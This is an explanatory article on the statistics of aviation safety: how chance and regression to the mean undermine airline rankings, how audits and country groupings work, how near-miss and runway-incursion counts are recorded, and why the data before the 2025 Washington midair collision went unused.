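The *Aviation Safety Data Accessibility Study Index*, which the consultancy GRA prepared for the FAA in 1997, makes the same point with a die. If six equally large airlines are equally safe, the chance that one of them has at least four of the industry's six crashes is the same as the chance of rolling the same number at least four times in six. The study puts that chance at around 10%. It is actually 5.2%, which is still not quite low enough to reject equal safety at the usual 5% level. Barnett's 1979 study of 58 airlines had gone further, finding that the differences among the 18 main American domestic airlines were smaller than chance alone would be expected to produce.

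### Regression to the mean

An airline at the bottom of a ranking has usually been unlucky and may also be less safe. Its luck is unlikely to be as bad in the next period, so its record will probably improve even if it changes nothing. For the same reason, the records of airlines at the top will probably get worse. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

USAir's death risk was about one-fifth that of the other big airlines combined in 1977–1986, but about five times theirs in 1987–1996. Barnett and Wang considered such a reversal more consistent with chance than with a lasting difference in safety.

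The FAA study shows the same instability in a ranking of eight anonymous airlines by death risk. Airlines without deaths are ranked by their number of flights.

| Airline | 1974–1983 | 1979–1988 | 1984–1993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| E | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| F | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| G | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| H | 3 | 8 | 8 |

Each period has a different leader, and each leader is in the bottom half in the other two periods. Neighbouring columns share five years of data, which makes the ranking look more stable than it is. The first and last columns share none, and the correlation between their ranks is −0.57, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. With eight airlines, that correlation could easily be chance, but a passenger who used the first ranking to choose an airline for the next decade would have gained nothing.

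Regression to the mean also makes remedies look effective. If a regulator inspects the three airlines with the worst records, their accident rates will probably fall afterwards even if the inspectors find nothing wrong.

### Pooling an airline's record with its peers

Reporting the raw rates overstates the differences between airlines, while giving every airline the average ignores their records. Empirical Bayes estimation is a compromise. It begins with an estimate based on a group of similar airlines, called the prior, and adjusts it as an airline builds up a record of its own:

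*pooled rate = (prior accidents + airline's accidents) ÷ (prior flights + airline's flights)*

Suppose a group of airlines averages 0.18 fatal accidents per million flights, and this average deserves as much weight as 10 million flights of an airline's own experience. Pooling then adds 1.8 fatal accidents and 10 million flights to each airline's record. An airline with 5 million flights and no fatal accidents has a pooled rate of 1.8 ÷ 15, or 0.12 per million. With one fatal accident, its rate is 2.8 ÷ 15, or 0.19 per million.

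| Fatal accidents in 5 million flights | Raw rate per million | Pooled rate per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

The pooled rates are uncertain too. The model's 95% range is about 0.01 to 0.35 for the airline without an accident and 0.04 to 0.46 for the airline with one. The airline that had the accident has a 30% chance of being the safer of the two.

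The weight of 10 million flights comes from how much the airlines in the group really differ, which an analyst can estimate from their accident counts. If all the airlines were equally safe, the variance of the counts (the square of their standard deviation) would equal their mean, as the Poisson model requires. If they differ, the variance is larger:

*variance ÷ mean = 1 + (flights per airline ÷ prior flights)*

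For airlines with 5 million flights each, a weight of 10 million corresponds to a ratio of 1.5. If the ratio is 1 or less, as Barnett's 1979 result implies for American airlines, the prior gets unlimited weight and every airline's estimate is the group average. The ratio is hard to measure because, with 20 airlines, chance alone would typically move it by about 0.3 in either direction. An analyst should therefore try several weights and see whether the conclusions change.

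### A rate based on 62,000 flights

In IATA's regional table for 2025, turboprops operated by airlines in the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS) have the highest accident rate, 64.86 per million flights, based on four accidents in about 62,000 flights. The same group had no accidents in 2024, so it went from joint first among the eight regions to last by a wide margin.

The 95% interval for the 2025 rate is 18 to 166 per million. Even the lower limit is well above the world average for turboprops, 3.70 per million over five years. At that average, a year with 62,000 flights would have four or more accidents about once in 10,000 years. Unless IATA's flight total is much too low, the group is therefore probably more dangerous than average, but the data do not show how much more.

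Pooling also leaves the size of the rate uncertain. With the world turboprop average as the prior, a weight of 500,000 flights reduces the estimate to about 10 per million, and a weight of 100,000 flights reduces it to about 27. When an estimate depends this much on an assumption, it is better to publish the count and the number of flights alongside the rate, as IATA does with its accident counts.

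### Three groups of countries

Groups of countries have enough flights for a meaningful comparison. Barnett (2010), in *Cross-National Differences in Aviation Safety Records*, studied scheduled passenger flights from 2000 to 2007 and found an average death risk of 1 in 3.0 million per flight. He said this average described few countries, if any. A model with three levels of risk fitted better, with one level for traditional rich countries, one for a middle group that included Brazil, India and South Korea, and one for the rest.

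The risk was seven times as high in the middle group as in the rich countries and 13 times as high in the poorest group, according to *Airline Passengers in Developing Countries Face 13 Times Risk of Crash* (2010), a release by the journal's publisher, INFORMS. The later ratios below come from Barnett's article on 2008–2012 and his slides on 2008–2017.

| Period | Middle group compared with safest | Riskiest group compared with safest |
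|---|---|---|
| 2000–2007 | 7 times | 13 times |
| 2008–2012 | 3 times | 33 times |
| 2008–2017, original groups | 2.9 times | 27 times |
| 2008–2017, revised groups | 5.1 times | 30 times |

All these ratios are for death risk per flight. For 2008–2012, the gap between the middle and safest groups was no longer statistically significant. The death risk per boarding was almost the same, at 1 in 16 million for the middle group and 1 in 18 million for the safest. Barnett had earlier wondered whether cultural differences, such as reluctance to challenge a captain, explained the middle group's poor record. After the 2008–2012 figures, he doubted that there was still a gap to explain.

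For 2008–2017, Barnett revised the groups and moved China and the Eastern European members of the EU into the safest one because of their results in that decade. China's death risk was 1 in 65 million per flight, and the Eastern European countries had no deaths. Moving the best performers out of the middle group widens the measured gap between the two groups, and some of those countries had probably been lucky as well as safe. In March 2022 a China Eastern Boeing 737 crashed, killing all 132 people on board. A fairer estimate of the gap would assign countries to groups first and then use only data from later years.

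The riskiest group's fatal crash rate is too high to be explained by chance. *How Safe Is It To Fly?* (Barnett, 2015) gives the counts for January 2008 to May 2015. The safest group had nine fatal crashes in 137 million flights, the middle group 14 in 51 million, and the riskiest group 54 in 29 million. Per flight, the middle group had about four times as many fatal crashes as the safest (95% interval 1.7 to 11), and the riskiest group had 28 times as many (95% interval 14 to 65). The riskiest group made 13% of the flights and had 70% of the fatal crashes.

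Deaths per boarding in the riskiest group roughly halved in 2018–2022, according to *Flying's never been safer, says MIT study*.

Ranking countries within the safest group is as futile as ranking American airlines. Barnett tested whether its members differed in 2008–2017 and found less variation than expected by chance. The United States had a lower death risk than the rest of the rich world in each decade from the 1960s to the 1980s, a higher one in the 1990s and 2000–2007, and a lower one again in 2008–2015. Countries within each of the other two groups did differ by the same test, but most have too few flights to be ranked.

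South Korea shows how quickly a country's position can change. Its airlines had no passenger deaths in 2008–2012, and even including the 2013 San Francisco crash, their record was better than all three groups'. In December 2024 a Jeju Air Boeing 737 crashed at Muan, killing 179 of the 181 people on board.

### Airlines flying the same routes

An airline's country group has a large effect on its pooled rate. Suppose an airline has had one fatal accident in 5 million flights, and the prior again has a weight of 10 million flights. If we use Barnett's revised death risks per flight in place of accident rates, the airline's estimated rate is 0.09 per million flights with the safest group as the prior and 0.90 with the riskiest.

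Inferring an airline's risk from the average for its group would be reasonable if the difference between groups came from the airlines themselves, but it may come from the places where they fly. Barnett calls this inference the ecological fallacy. He and Wang tested it by comparing airlines from rich and developing countries on routes where both compete, such as Paris to Karachi. In 1987–1996 the rich countries' airlines had 4.03 full-loss equivalents in 2.5 million flights on these routes, and the developing countries' airlines had 4.98 in 3 million. Both groups had a death risk of about 1 in 600,000 per flight.

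For the rich countries' airlines, that was about eight times the 1 in 5 million risk on international flights within the rich world. Difficult terrain, poorer airports and weaker air traffic control would affect every airline flying there. Barnett's later figures, for 2000–2015, give 1 in 2 million for the rich countries' airlines and 1 in 2.5 million for the others. He concludes that when two airlines compete on a route, safety is very rarely a reason to prefer one of them.

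The evidence for this rule is weaker than it looks. Four events against five are compatible with the rich countries' airlines being anywhere from about five times safer to more than four times as dangerous. Barnett and Wang also had to estimate the number of flights from samples. The airlines from developing countries that fly to Paris or Tokyo are not typical of their countries, because they are often national carriers with large jets and foreign regulators have allowed them in. Their record is little evidence of how safe a small domestic airline in the same country is.

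### Audits and government lists as substitutes

Individual airlines have too few accidents to rank, but researchers can pool many airlines to test whether some characteristic is associated with a higher accident rate. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose studied 35 large American passenger airlines over 1957–1986 and found that less profitable airlines had more accidents and incidents, particularly among the smaller carriers. This shows which kind of airline may deserve attention, but not that any particular airline is unsafe.

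**IATA's audit.** The characteristic that IATA promotes is registration under its Operational Safety Audit (IOSA), which checks an airline against more than 900 standards. In 2025 registered airlines had 0.98 accidents per million flights and unregistered airlines 2.55. Over the whole period from 2005, according to IATA (2023), the rates were 1.40 and 3.49. The gap changes a lot from year to year:

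| Year | Registered | Unregistered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.70 | 2.82 | 4.0 |
| 2023 | 0.95 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2024 | 0.92 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 2025 | 0.98 | 2.55 | 2.6 |

The rates for unregistered airlines in 2023 and 2024 are calculated from accident and flight counts in IATA's report on 2024, and IATA changed its definition of an accident during these years. The gap is still unlikely to be due to chance. The 2025 rates imply about 30 accidents among registered airlines and 21 among the others, which gives a 95% interval of 1.4 to 4.6 for the ratio of the two rates.

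IATA's *Fact sheet safety audits* (2026) describes the audit as "demonstrated to improve safety performance". Comparing registered and unregistered airlines does not demonstrate this, because airlines choose whether to register. An airline with money, modern aircraft and a competent regulator is more likely to apply and pass, and would probably have had fewer accidents anyway.

Aircraft type alone could explain part of the gap between registered and unregistered airlines. In 2025, turboprops had 4.08 accidents per million flights and jets had 1.03. If turboprops made 5% of registered airlines' flights and 25% of unregistered airlines' flights, the unregistered airlines' accident rate would be 1.5 times that of the registered airlines even if the audit had no effect. These shares are assumed, but they roughly match the world total.

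IATA reports that its members had 0.72 accidents per million flights in 2025 and non-members had 3.09. If all members are registered, subtracting their totals from those of all registered airlines leaves about nine accidents in 1.5 million flights for registered non-members. That is about 6 accidents per million flights, higher than the 2.55 for airlines without the audit. There were 94 registered non-members in May 2026.

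One year of data is too little to conclude that registered non-members are more dangerous, and the same subtraction for 2024 leaves only two accidents. But the result suggests that the low accident rate of registered airlines is due in large part to IATA's members, which include most of the world's large carriers. A better way to test the audit would be to track airlines before and after they registered and compare them with similar airlines that did not. That comparison would still need to allow for regression to the mean if airlines tend to sign up after an accident.

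ICAO audits governments, not airlines. Its auditors check whether a state has the laws, inspectors and procedures to oversee aviation, and they score the state by the percentage of requirements it meets. The world average reached 69% in 2025. After the first full round of audits, the Flight Safety Foundation reported ICAO's claim that the scores correlate with accident rates.

Spence (2013), in *International Standardization Compliance in Aviation*, found that states that complied more closely with international standards had lower fatality rates, whatever their wealth or the size of their airline industry. Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues (2015), in *International standardization compliance in aviation*, found a similar relationship using negative binomial regression, which allows for counts that vary more than the Poisson model predicts. National income and population were also associated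 with fatality rates. Better oversight may well prevent accidents, but well-run states also tend to have better airports and newer fleets, and neither study could randomly assign states to good or bad oversight.

The scores are not always reliable. Bills (2025), in *Surfing ICAO's USOAP CMA online database*, tracked the published scores for accident investigation, one of the eight areas that ICAO audits. The Netherlands scored 72.7% in September 2022, 6.9% in April 2023 and 68.6% in December 2024, although the date of its last audit remained 2008. The world average rose from 53.4% to 54.0% and then 54.6% within minutes one day in April 2023. Eight of the 12 states in his sample had questionable data. He found no satisfactory explanation, and ICAO had not replied to his draft paper when he presented the findings.

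Even a correct score would be a poor basis for ranking rich countries. In July 2024 the United States scored 76.4% for accident investigation and Argentina 89.3%, but few people would conclude that Argentina's airlines are safer.

The FAA also rates countries on how well they regulate their airlines. Under its *IASA Results Definitions*, a country is in Category 1 if its aviation authority oversees airlines to ICAO standards and in Category 2 if it does not. After a downgrade, the country's airlines cannot change their existing services to the United States, and their code-sharing with American airlines is suspended. An FAA official quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation thought the programme had probably done more for international aviation safety than any other, but this is an informed opinion rather than a measured effect on accident rates. Because there are only two categories, a country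 that barely meets the standards gets the same rating as the best.

The European Union publishes a list of airlines that it bans or restricts, and for some countries it bans every airline certified by the national authority. A ban can protect passengers on European routes, but its effect on accident rates is hard to measure. A banned airline stops flying to Europe, so its accident rates before and after the ban cover different flights. If a crash helped put the airline on the list, its rate is also likely to fall afterwards through regression to the mean. Absence from the list means only that the EU has not found grounds for a ban, so the list cannot be used to compare the safety of the remaining airlines.

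American regulators' inspection and enforcement records have not been a better substitute. *Safety Data*, another part of the 1997 FAA study, found little or no statistical evidence that these records predicted an American airline's accidents.

### How commercial rankings are built

In 1997 the Air Travelers Association, a group in Washington, issued safety report cards for airlines around the world. Barnett and Wang reproduce its formula for 1987–1996:

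*score = 100 − 10,000 × (accidents that killed passengers) ÷ (departures in thousands)*

In effect, an airline lost ten points for each fatal accident per million departures. A score of 90 or more earned an A, and a score below 60 earned an F.

An airline with 200,000 departures and no fatal accidents scored 100. If one passenger died in an accident, the score fell to 50 and the grade from A to F. The 95% interval for the airline's rate after that accident would run from 0.13 to 28 per million departures, which covers every grade. An airline the size of American, with 7.2 million departures, could have had seven fatal accidents and still received an A. With the pooled estimate described above, the small airline would have scored 98 without the accident and 97 with it.

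AirlineRatings, a website that awards safety stars, relies partly on IATA's audit. Petersen (2023) explains in *Which airlines have the lowest accident rates?* that the site gives extra stars to airlines that pass because the audit "lowers the accident rate dramatically". Her evidence is IATA's comparison of registered and unregistered airlines, so the stars have the same selection problem. They are steadier than the report cards because a single accident does not automatically remove an airline from the registry. But the registry had 449 airlines in May 2026, and stars for being on it don't help a passenger choose between them.

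## Counting near misses and judging the counts

Most airlines and airports have too few accidents for accident rates to show which are safer, so safety staff also count near misses. American airports have about 1,700 runway incursions a year, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is wrongly on the protected area of a runway. A count that large is fairly precise, but it depends on who or what records the events. When an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington in January 2025, the Army had no record of near misses around the airport. Airline pilots had reported 85 close calls with helicopters there, and radar data showed 15,214 encounters.

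### How an event gets into the record

| Source | An event enters when | What it misses | What moves the count without a change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reports | Someone notices an event on an official list and files a report | Events that break no rule or that nobody noticed | A new list or form, or stricter enforcement |
| Voluntary reports | A pilot, controller or mechanic decides to describe it | Events that seemed normal, embarrassing or not worth the time | Better legal protection, a publicity campaign, a recent crash in the news |
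| Flight recorders | A recorded value crosses a set limit | Aircraft outside the programme and values that the recorder does not store | New limits, or new airlines and aircraft types joining |
| Radar and position broadcasts | Two tracks come closer than a set distance | Aircraft and vehicles without transponders, and whether the pilots could see each other | A new threshold or better coverage |
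| Pilot surveys | A pilot in the sample remembers it when asked | Events the crew never noticed | New wording, a different recall period or a different mix of pilots |

**Mandatory reports.** American controllers must file a report when they suspect that aircraft have come closer than the rules allow. But the rules set no fixed distance for visual separation, in which a pilot who sees the other aircraft takes responsibility for avoiding it. A very close pass can therefore be legal, and in that case nobody has to report a loss of separation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined ten sources of near-miss data in its final report on the Washington collision, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). Controllers filed 172,518 mandatory reports about Washington airspace between March 2013 and March 2024, and only 90 described close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes.

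A change in record-keeping alone can reduce a count of near misses to zero. The FAA has a database of near mid-air collisions, which it defines as encounters where a collision was possible because aircraft passed within 500 feet of each other, or any encounter that a crew reports as a collision hazard. The FAA stopped adding to the public version after a software change in 2021, so the count in that version drops to zero that spring.

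**Voluntary reports.** Airline pilots who report an honest mistake through the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) are protected from discipline based on that report. Controllers have a similar program, and NASA has run a confidential one for everyone in aviation since 1976. These reports often include explanations that radar data cannot provide. In April 2024 a pilot told NASA that a helicopter had been about 300 feet below the aircraft on the approach to Washington and that controllers had given no warning. The pilot suggested better separation between the two kinds of traffic.

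The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2014), which audits the FAA, found that a change in the reporting process had increased the number of runway safety reports, and that establishing a new baseline would take several years. Reports can also overlap because a pilot and a controller may describe the same event in different systems.

Analysts of recorded flight data see only what the equipment stores. Almost all flights in the FAA's data-sharing programme record resolution advisories, but only about 42% record traffic advisories, the milder warnings that another aircraft is near. The collision avoidance system also issues no resolution advisories below 900 feet during descent, because it would produce too many false alarms near the ground. An aircraft about to land can therefore pass dangerously close to another without adding to the count of resolution advisories.

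**Radar and position broadcasts.** The FAA has two systems that can find encounters nobody noticed. Aviation Risk Identification and Assessment (ARIA) combines the distance between two aircraft, their projected closest approach and their closing speed into an index, and sends the riskier cases to a reviewer. The Performance Data Analysis and Reporting System (PDARS) reconstructs whole flight paths, mainly to study efficiency. Neither system shows whether the pilots had each other in sight, so they can't distinguish a well-managed pass from a lucky one.

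Pilot surveys don't rely on pilots choosing to file reports, because interviewers contact the pilots. NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS) conducted more than 20,000 telephone interviews with airline pilots from 2001 to 2004. Interviewers asked how much each pilot had flown recently and how often each of a long list of events had happened. Because the same pilots supplied both the event counts and the flying exposure, their answers could be used to calculate event rates, an advantage over reports that have no denominator.

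NASA at first refused to release the results. The Associated Press reported in 2007 that the agency feared alarming passengers, and that the survey implied at least twice as many near collisions and runway incursions as other government systems showed. The National Research Council then reviewed the project and advised against using the public data to estimate rates or trends. It found that the sample had too many captains and too many pilots of wide-body jets, that some questions combined events with different causes, and that some answers were implausible. NASA had also altered the public data to protect the pilots' identities.

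Even a perfect sample could include the same near collision twice, because both crews may report it. Boeing similarly counts each collision between airliners twice.

### Grading severity

The FAA grades runway incursions by how close they came to a collision. Category A events nearly ended in a collision. Category B events involved reduced separation and a significant potential for a collision. Category C events left ample time or distance to avoid a collision, and Category D events had no immediate effect on safety. Grading can take weeks, and the FAA warns on its *Runway Safety Statistics* page that the counts may change at any time.

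Unlike an FAA grade, the European risk classification scheme accounts for how many people were in danger. National authorities in the European Union have had to use it since 2023. The assessor first chooses the most likely accident the event could have become and how many people it could have killed, which gives a letter from A for no likelihood of an accident to X for an extreme catastrophe. The assessor then considers eight barriers, such as procedures, warning systems and a late recovery by the crew, and adds up the weights of those that worked or remained. The total gives a digit from 9 down to 0, where 0 means nothing was left to prevent the accident.

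If two private aeroplanes narrowly miss each other on a runway, and two full airliners do the same elsewhere, both events are Category A in the United States. In Europe they would have the same digit but different letters, so the airliners would rank higher. The European scheme suits a regulator who wants to prevent deaths, but two assessors may imagine different outcomes for the same event.

The FAA also combines graded incursions into a weighted index. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, the index for commercial aviation was 0.08 per million operations in fiscal year 2024, against a limit of 0.38. Measured surface risk could therefore have quadrupled without exceeding the limit.

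### Runway incursions in the United States

At the start of fiscal year 2008, the FAA adopted ICAO's definition of a runway incursion. It had previously counted only events that created a collision hazard or a loss of separation, and had classified the rest as "surface incidents". Fiscal year 2007 had 370 incursions under the old definition and 891 under the new one, so the change in definition alone multiplied the count by 2.4. Nearly all the additional events were minor.

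The current definition of a runway incursion, given in the FAA's *Runway Incursion Mitigation Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Summary Report* (2026), covers any incorrect presence on the protected area. The Department of Transportation's plan for fiscal year 2026 still describes incursions as creating a collision hazard or a loss of separation. A reader relying on that description would think all of the roughly 1,700 incursions a year were close to a collision.

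American figures also mix calendar years with the government's fiscal years, which run from October to September.

| Period | All incursions | Categories A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2016 | | 19 |
| Fiscal 2017 | | 8 |
| Fiscal 2023 | 1,760 | |
| Calendar 2023 | | 21 or 22 |
| Fiscal 2024 | 1,758 | 9 |
| Calendar 2024, early count | 1,661 | 7 |
| 2025, probably calendar | Over 1,600 | Probably 13 |

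The figures for 2016 and 2017 come from the Flight Safety Foundation. *U.S. Runway Incursions Drive New Safety Push* (2025), from the trade publication AIN, gives 1,760 incursions for "2023" and 1,758 for "2024". Ryan's *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025* confirms that 1,758 is the fiscal-year total, so 1,760 is almost certainly a fiscal-year total too. Megaproject's *U.S. Runway Safety Improved in 2024, FAA Data Shows*, which reproduces an Aviation Week article, gives 1,661 for 2024. This must be the calendar-year total, since it differs from the fiscal-year one.

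The two totals for 2024 both include January to September, so the difference between them means that 97 fewer incursions were recorded in October to December 2024 than in the same months of 2023. This would be a steep fall, since a normal quarter has about 430, but some of it may only reflect reports that had not yet reached the database. A third total, 1,268 for calendar 2024, covers incursions that an FAA programme had placed on a map, according to AIN (2026).

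It is harder to tell whether the FAA's 2025 figures cover the calendar year or the fiscal year. The FAA said that total incursions fell about 1%, to over 1,600, and that serious incursions rose 44%. The total is probably for the calendar year, because a 1% fall from the 2024 calendar total of 1,661 gives about 1,644, while the same fall from the fiscal total would give about 1,740. But the 44% rise doesn't fit the calendar 2024 count of seven serious incursions, since ten would be a 43% rise and eleven a 57% rise. The only starting count below 16 that fits is nine, rising to 13. Nine is the fiscal 2024 count, as Ryan points out, but the calendar count may also have risen from seven to nine as the FAA finished grading incursions.

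Whichever year it was, a rise from nine to 13 is weak evidence of a real increase (p = 0.52). The data are compatible with anything from a fall of more than 40% to a nearly fourfold rise. Chance could also easily explain the 1% fall in the total.

The earlier drop from 22 serious incursions to seven is much less likely to be chance alone (p = 0.008). The FAA credits its 2023 safety campaign, according to AVweb's *Study Finds Runway Incursion Hotspots at U.S. Airports*. But serious incursions had been rising since 2017 and peaked in 2023, and the FAA launched the campaign in response to a run of close calls, so regression to the mean would have produced some of the improvement anyway. The fall from 19 to eight in fiscal 2017 did not last.

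Only about one incursion in 195 was serious in fiscal 2024, and the serious ones have different causes. Pilot deviations accounted for nearly 62% of all incursions that year, but the study that AVweb describes found that controller errors contributed to most serious ones (Categories A and B). Better pilot training could therefore reduce the total number of incursions even if serious ones increased. Whether minor incidents in general predict serious ones has to be tested separately.

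The inspector general's March 2025 audit found that the FAA lacked an integrated approach to analysing runway incursions. AIN's *FAA Progressing on Runway Safety Recommendations* (2025) reports that the agency mostly studied one airport at a time and that its divisions did not share all their data. The FAA had searched data from its airline data-sharing programme for new trends in incursions but concluded that the data lacked the necessary context. It accepted all five of the auditors' recommendations, including a common safety dashboard.

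A year later, on 22 March 2026, an Air Canada Express regional jet landing at New York's LaGuardia airport hit a fire truck on the runway. The incursion killed the captain and first officer and injured 39 other people, six of them seriously. According to AVweb's *NTSB Prelim*, which summarizes the preliminary report, the controller cleared the truck to cross when the jet was about 130 feet above the ground and a quarter of a mile from the runway. He told the truck to stop eight seconds later and again eight seconds after that, but it kept accelerating.

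The airport's surface radar gave no alert because seven emergency vehicles were moving together without transponders, and the system could not tell them apart or predict the conflict. If the truck had stopped a few metres onto the runway, there would have been no alert to count, and the event would have been recorded only if somebody reported it.

The investigation continues. According to the preliminary report, two controllers were on duty, as scheduled for that shift. ABC7 New York's *2 air traffic controllers left early on night of deadly LaGuardia plane* (2026) reports that the FAA determined in August that two controllers had left work an hour early that night. Neither fact shows whether more staff would have prevented the collision.

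### The collision near Washington

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided at about 278 feet with a PSA Airlines jet that was about to land on runway 33 at Reagan National Airport, killing everyone on both aircraft. The helicopter was flying down the Potomac on Route 4, a charted helicopter path that passed beneath the approach to the runway and had a ceiling of 200 feet. Even at that ceiling, a helicopter directly over the riverbank would have passed only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal glide path.

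Within weeks of the collision, investigators received their first counts of close encounters between airliners and helicopters near the airport from the FAA's data-sharing programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). Price (2026), who led the NTSB's safety data group, reports in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that later estimates conflicted with these counts. The investigators then learned that the FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter.

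| Count | What qualified | Period | Who could see it before the collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,214 (390 a month) | Airliner and helicopter less than 1 nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 ft vertically | Oct 2021 – Dec 2024 | FAA and ASIAS analysts, from ARIA |
| 85 (2.2 a month) | Less than 1,500 ft horizontally and less than 200 ft vertically | Oct 2021 – Dec 2024 | The same |
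| 4,067 (65.6 a month) | Within 1,000 ft, helicopters on Routes 1 and 4 only | Jan 2018 – Feb 2025 | FAA air traffic staff, from PDARS |
| 348 (5.6 a month) | Within 500 ft, same routes | Jan 2018 – Feb 2025 | The same |
| 366 (15.3 a month) | Resolution advisory within 10 nautical miles of the airport, caused by any aircraft | Apr 2023 – Mar 2025 | FAA, and the public through position broadcasts |
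| 78 (1.6 a month) | Resolution advisory caused by a helicopter, from airline recorders | 2021 – 2024 | ASIAS, and each airline for its own flights |
| 85 (about 18 a year) | Pilot's voluntary report of a close call with a helicopter | Feb 2020 – Oct 2024 | ASIAS, and each airline for its own pilots |

The monthly rate of radar encounters at the same airport ranges from 2.2 to 390, mostly because the thresholds differ. A nautical mile is 6,076 feet, and a helicopter at 200 feet will often come within that distance of a landing jet while both crews follow normal procedure. Most of the 15,214 events that Daleo called "near misses" in the magazine FLYING were probably routine, but they do show how heavily the airport relied on pilots to see and avoid each other. The PDARS figures use a shorter distance and leave out helicopters away from the two routes.

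Two counts in the table happen to be 85, one from radar and one from pilots' reports. The final report gives the 85 radar events as 0.004% of the 944,179 commercial operations, but the correct share is 0.009%. Its PDARS monthly averages imply 62 months of data, although the stated period has 86. The difference is exactly two years, perhaps because the analysts left out pandemic traffic.

Comparing the sources gives a rough idea of how much went unreported. On the two helicopter routes alone, PDARS data show about 67 encounters a year within 500 feet, the distance the FAA uses to define a near mid-air collision. Pilots reported about 18 close calls a year through ASAP. Even if every report described one of those 67 encounters, about three-quarters would be missing from ASAP. The FAA's near mid-air collision database lists 30 events near the airport in 34 years.

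Counts of resolution advisories can miss conflicts near the ground because the collision-avoidance system suppresses these advisories below 900 feet. The collision at Washington happened at under a third of that height. From 2020 to 2025, aircraft there had 13.9 resolution advisories per 10,000 flights, against 21.7 nationwide. That rate made the airport, which ranked 114th of 257, look safer than average. The same recorders logged 111 traffic advisories a month caused by helicopters, about 70 times the number of resolution advisories, even though about half of the airliners using the airport did not record traffic advisories.

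Helicopters also flew above their route's ceiling. On the northern segment of Route 4, which includes the collision site, 260 of 523 flights (49%) did so at least once between January 2024 and January 2025. A single radar point above the limit was enough to count a flight. Of all the radar points, 17% were above the limit, which is closer to the share of time helicopters spent too high. Airline recorder data also indicate that the helicopter may have been above its ceiling in over half of the 78 resolution advisories, and two-thirds of those encounters happened at night.

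### Why nobody acted

No organisation had all the information. The Army did not take part in ASIAS, had no flight data monitoring for its helicopters, and received no near-miss reports about the airport from its crews. Its pilots often did not know that they had triggered an alert in an airliner. One civilian helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its flights had contributed to such alerts.

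PSA Airlines tracked resolution advisories, which are not issued at the low altitudes that mattered, and had no access to radar proximity data. The airline could compare its figures with other airlines' through ASIAS, but only after three to six months. ASIAS had identified a cluster of resolution advisories near two bridges but could not detect the encounters closer to the runway.

The FAA had the radar data but used PDARS mainly for efficiency, and never totalled the close encounters or altitude violations before the DCA midair collision. ARIA automatically flagged 874 encounters near the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, but FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near mid-air collision because they mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chair Homendy told Congress that these reviews were subjective. She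 cited an FAA safety manager who admitted that reviewers differed in what they saw as a possible collision and did not normally search the voluntary reports.

After a near collision between a military helicopter and a regional jet in the same place in 2013, a group of controllers at the airport proposed moving or removing that section of Route 4. They repeated the proposal in later years, and members recalled never being told why it failed. The FAA also rejected their request to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, saying the term applied to ground movements. The NTSB's statement of probable cause includes both the failure to review the available data and the failure to act on such recommendations.

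The NTSB already knew which airport to examine. Nobody has published comparable counts for other busy airports with helicopter routes, so it is hard to say whether either count, 390 encounters a month or 5.6, would have stood out. An analyst in 2024 would have needed that comparison to decide which airport to fix first.

In January 2026 the NTSB asked the FAA to adopt an objective definition of a close encounter and create a public database of encounters and their locations (A-26-37). It also asked the FAA to notify the crews and operators involved in near collisions and resolution advisories while the data still exist (A-26-38). A single distance threshold would not be enough for the database, since the loosest one at Washington mostly captured routine traffic and the tightest yielded about two events a month. Publishing counts at several distances would let users see both how often aircraft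 get close and how often they get very close.

The NTSB's investigation page, *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, includes the wording of both recommendations but no reply from the FAA. At the NTSB's 2025 hearing, FAA officials acknowledged that the air traffic organization had missed the warning signs. Since the collision, the FAA has used objective proximity data to look for conflicts at airports with helicopter routes, but its published analysis left out Washington. In January 2026, the FAA told the NTSB that it had studied Washington separately and changed the helicopter chart, but it had not given the NTSB that study by the time of the final report.

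## Testing whether minor incidents predict crashes

Incident counts are useful for measuring safety only if they help predict the risk of a crash. Many safety managers assume they do because of the accident pyramid, a diagram with a few serious accidents at the top, more minor accidents below them and a wide base of near misses. If the layers always kept the same proportions, an airline could estimate its risk of a fatal accident from its incident count and reduce that risk by having fewer incidents.

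### Heinrich's ratio

The pyramid comes from *Industrial Accident Prevention*, a 1931 book by H. W. Heinrich, who had worked mostly in insurance. He estimated that out of 330 accidents, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. He wanted companies to investigate all 330 rather than wait for somebody to get hurt.

Nobody can check Heinrich's ratio, because the data behind it are missing. *Reviewing Heinrich* (Manuele, 2011) describes an unsuccessful search for them. Dan Petersen, who co-wrote the fifth edition of Heinrich's book, had only the earlier editions to work from. The size of the sample is also unclear. Heinrich's fourth edition mentions more than 5,000 cases, while *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) gives about 50,000. Manuele doubts that the database existed. In a sample of 5,000,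 more than 4,500 accidents would have injured nobody, and companies rarely kept files on such accidents.

Heinrich also changed his description of the 330 accidents without citing new data. In the first edition he wrote that they all had the same cause. In the second he dropped that statement and called them "of the same kind", and in the third he added that they involved the same person. Manuele points out that, taken literally, the ratio gives a builder who falls from the tenth floor a 10 in 11 chance of escaping unhurt.

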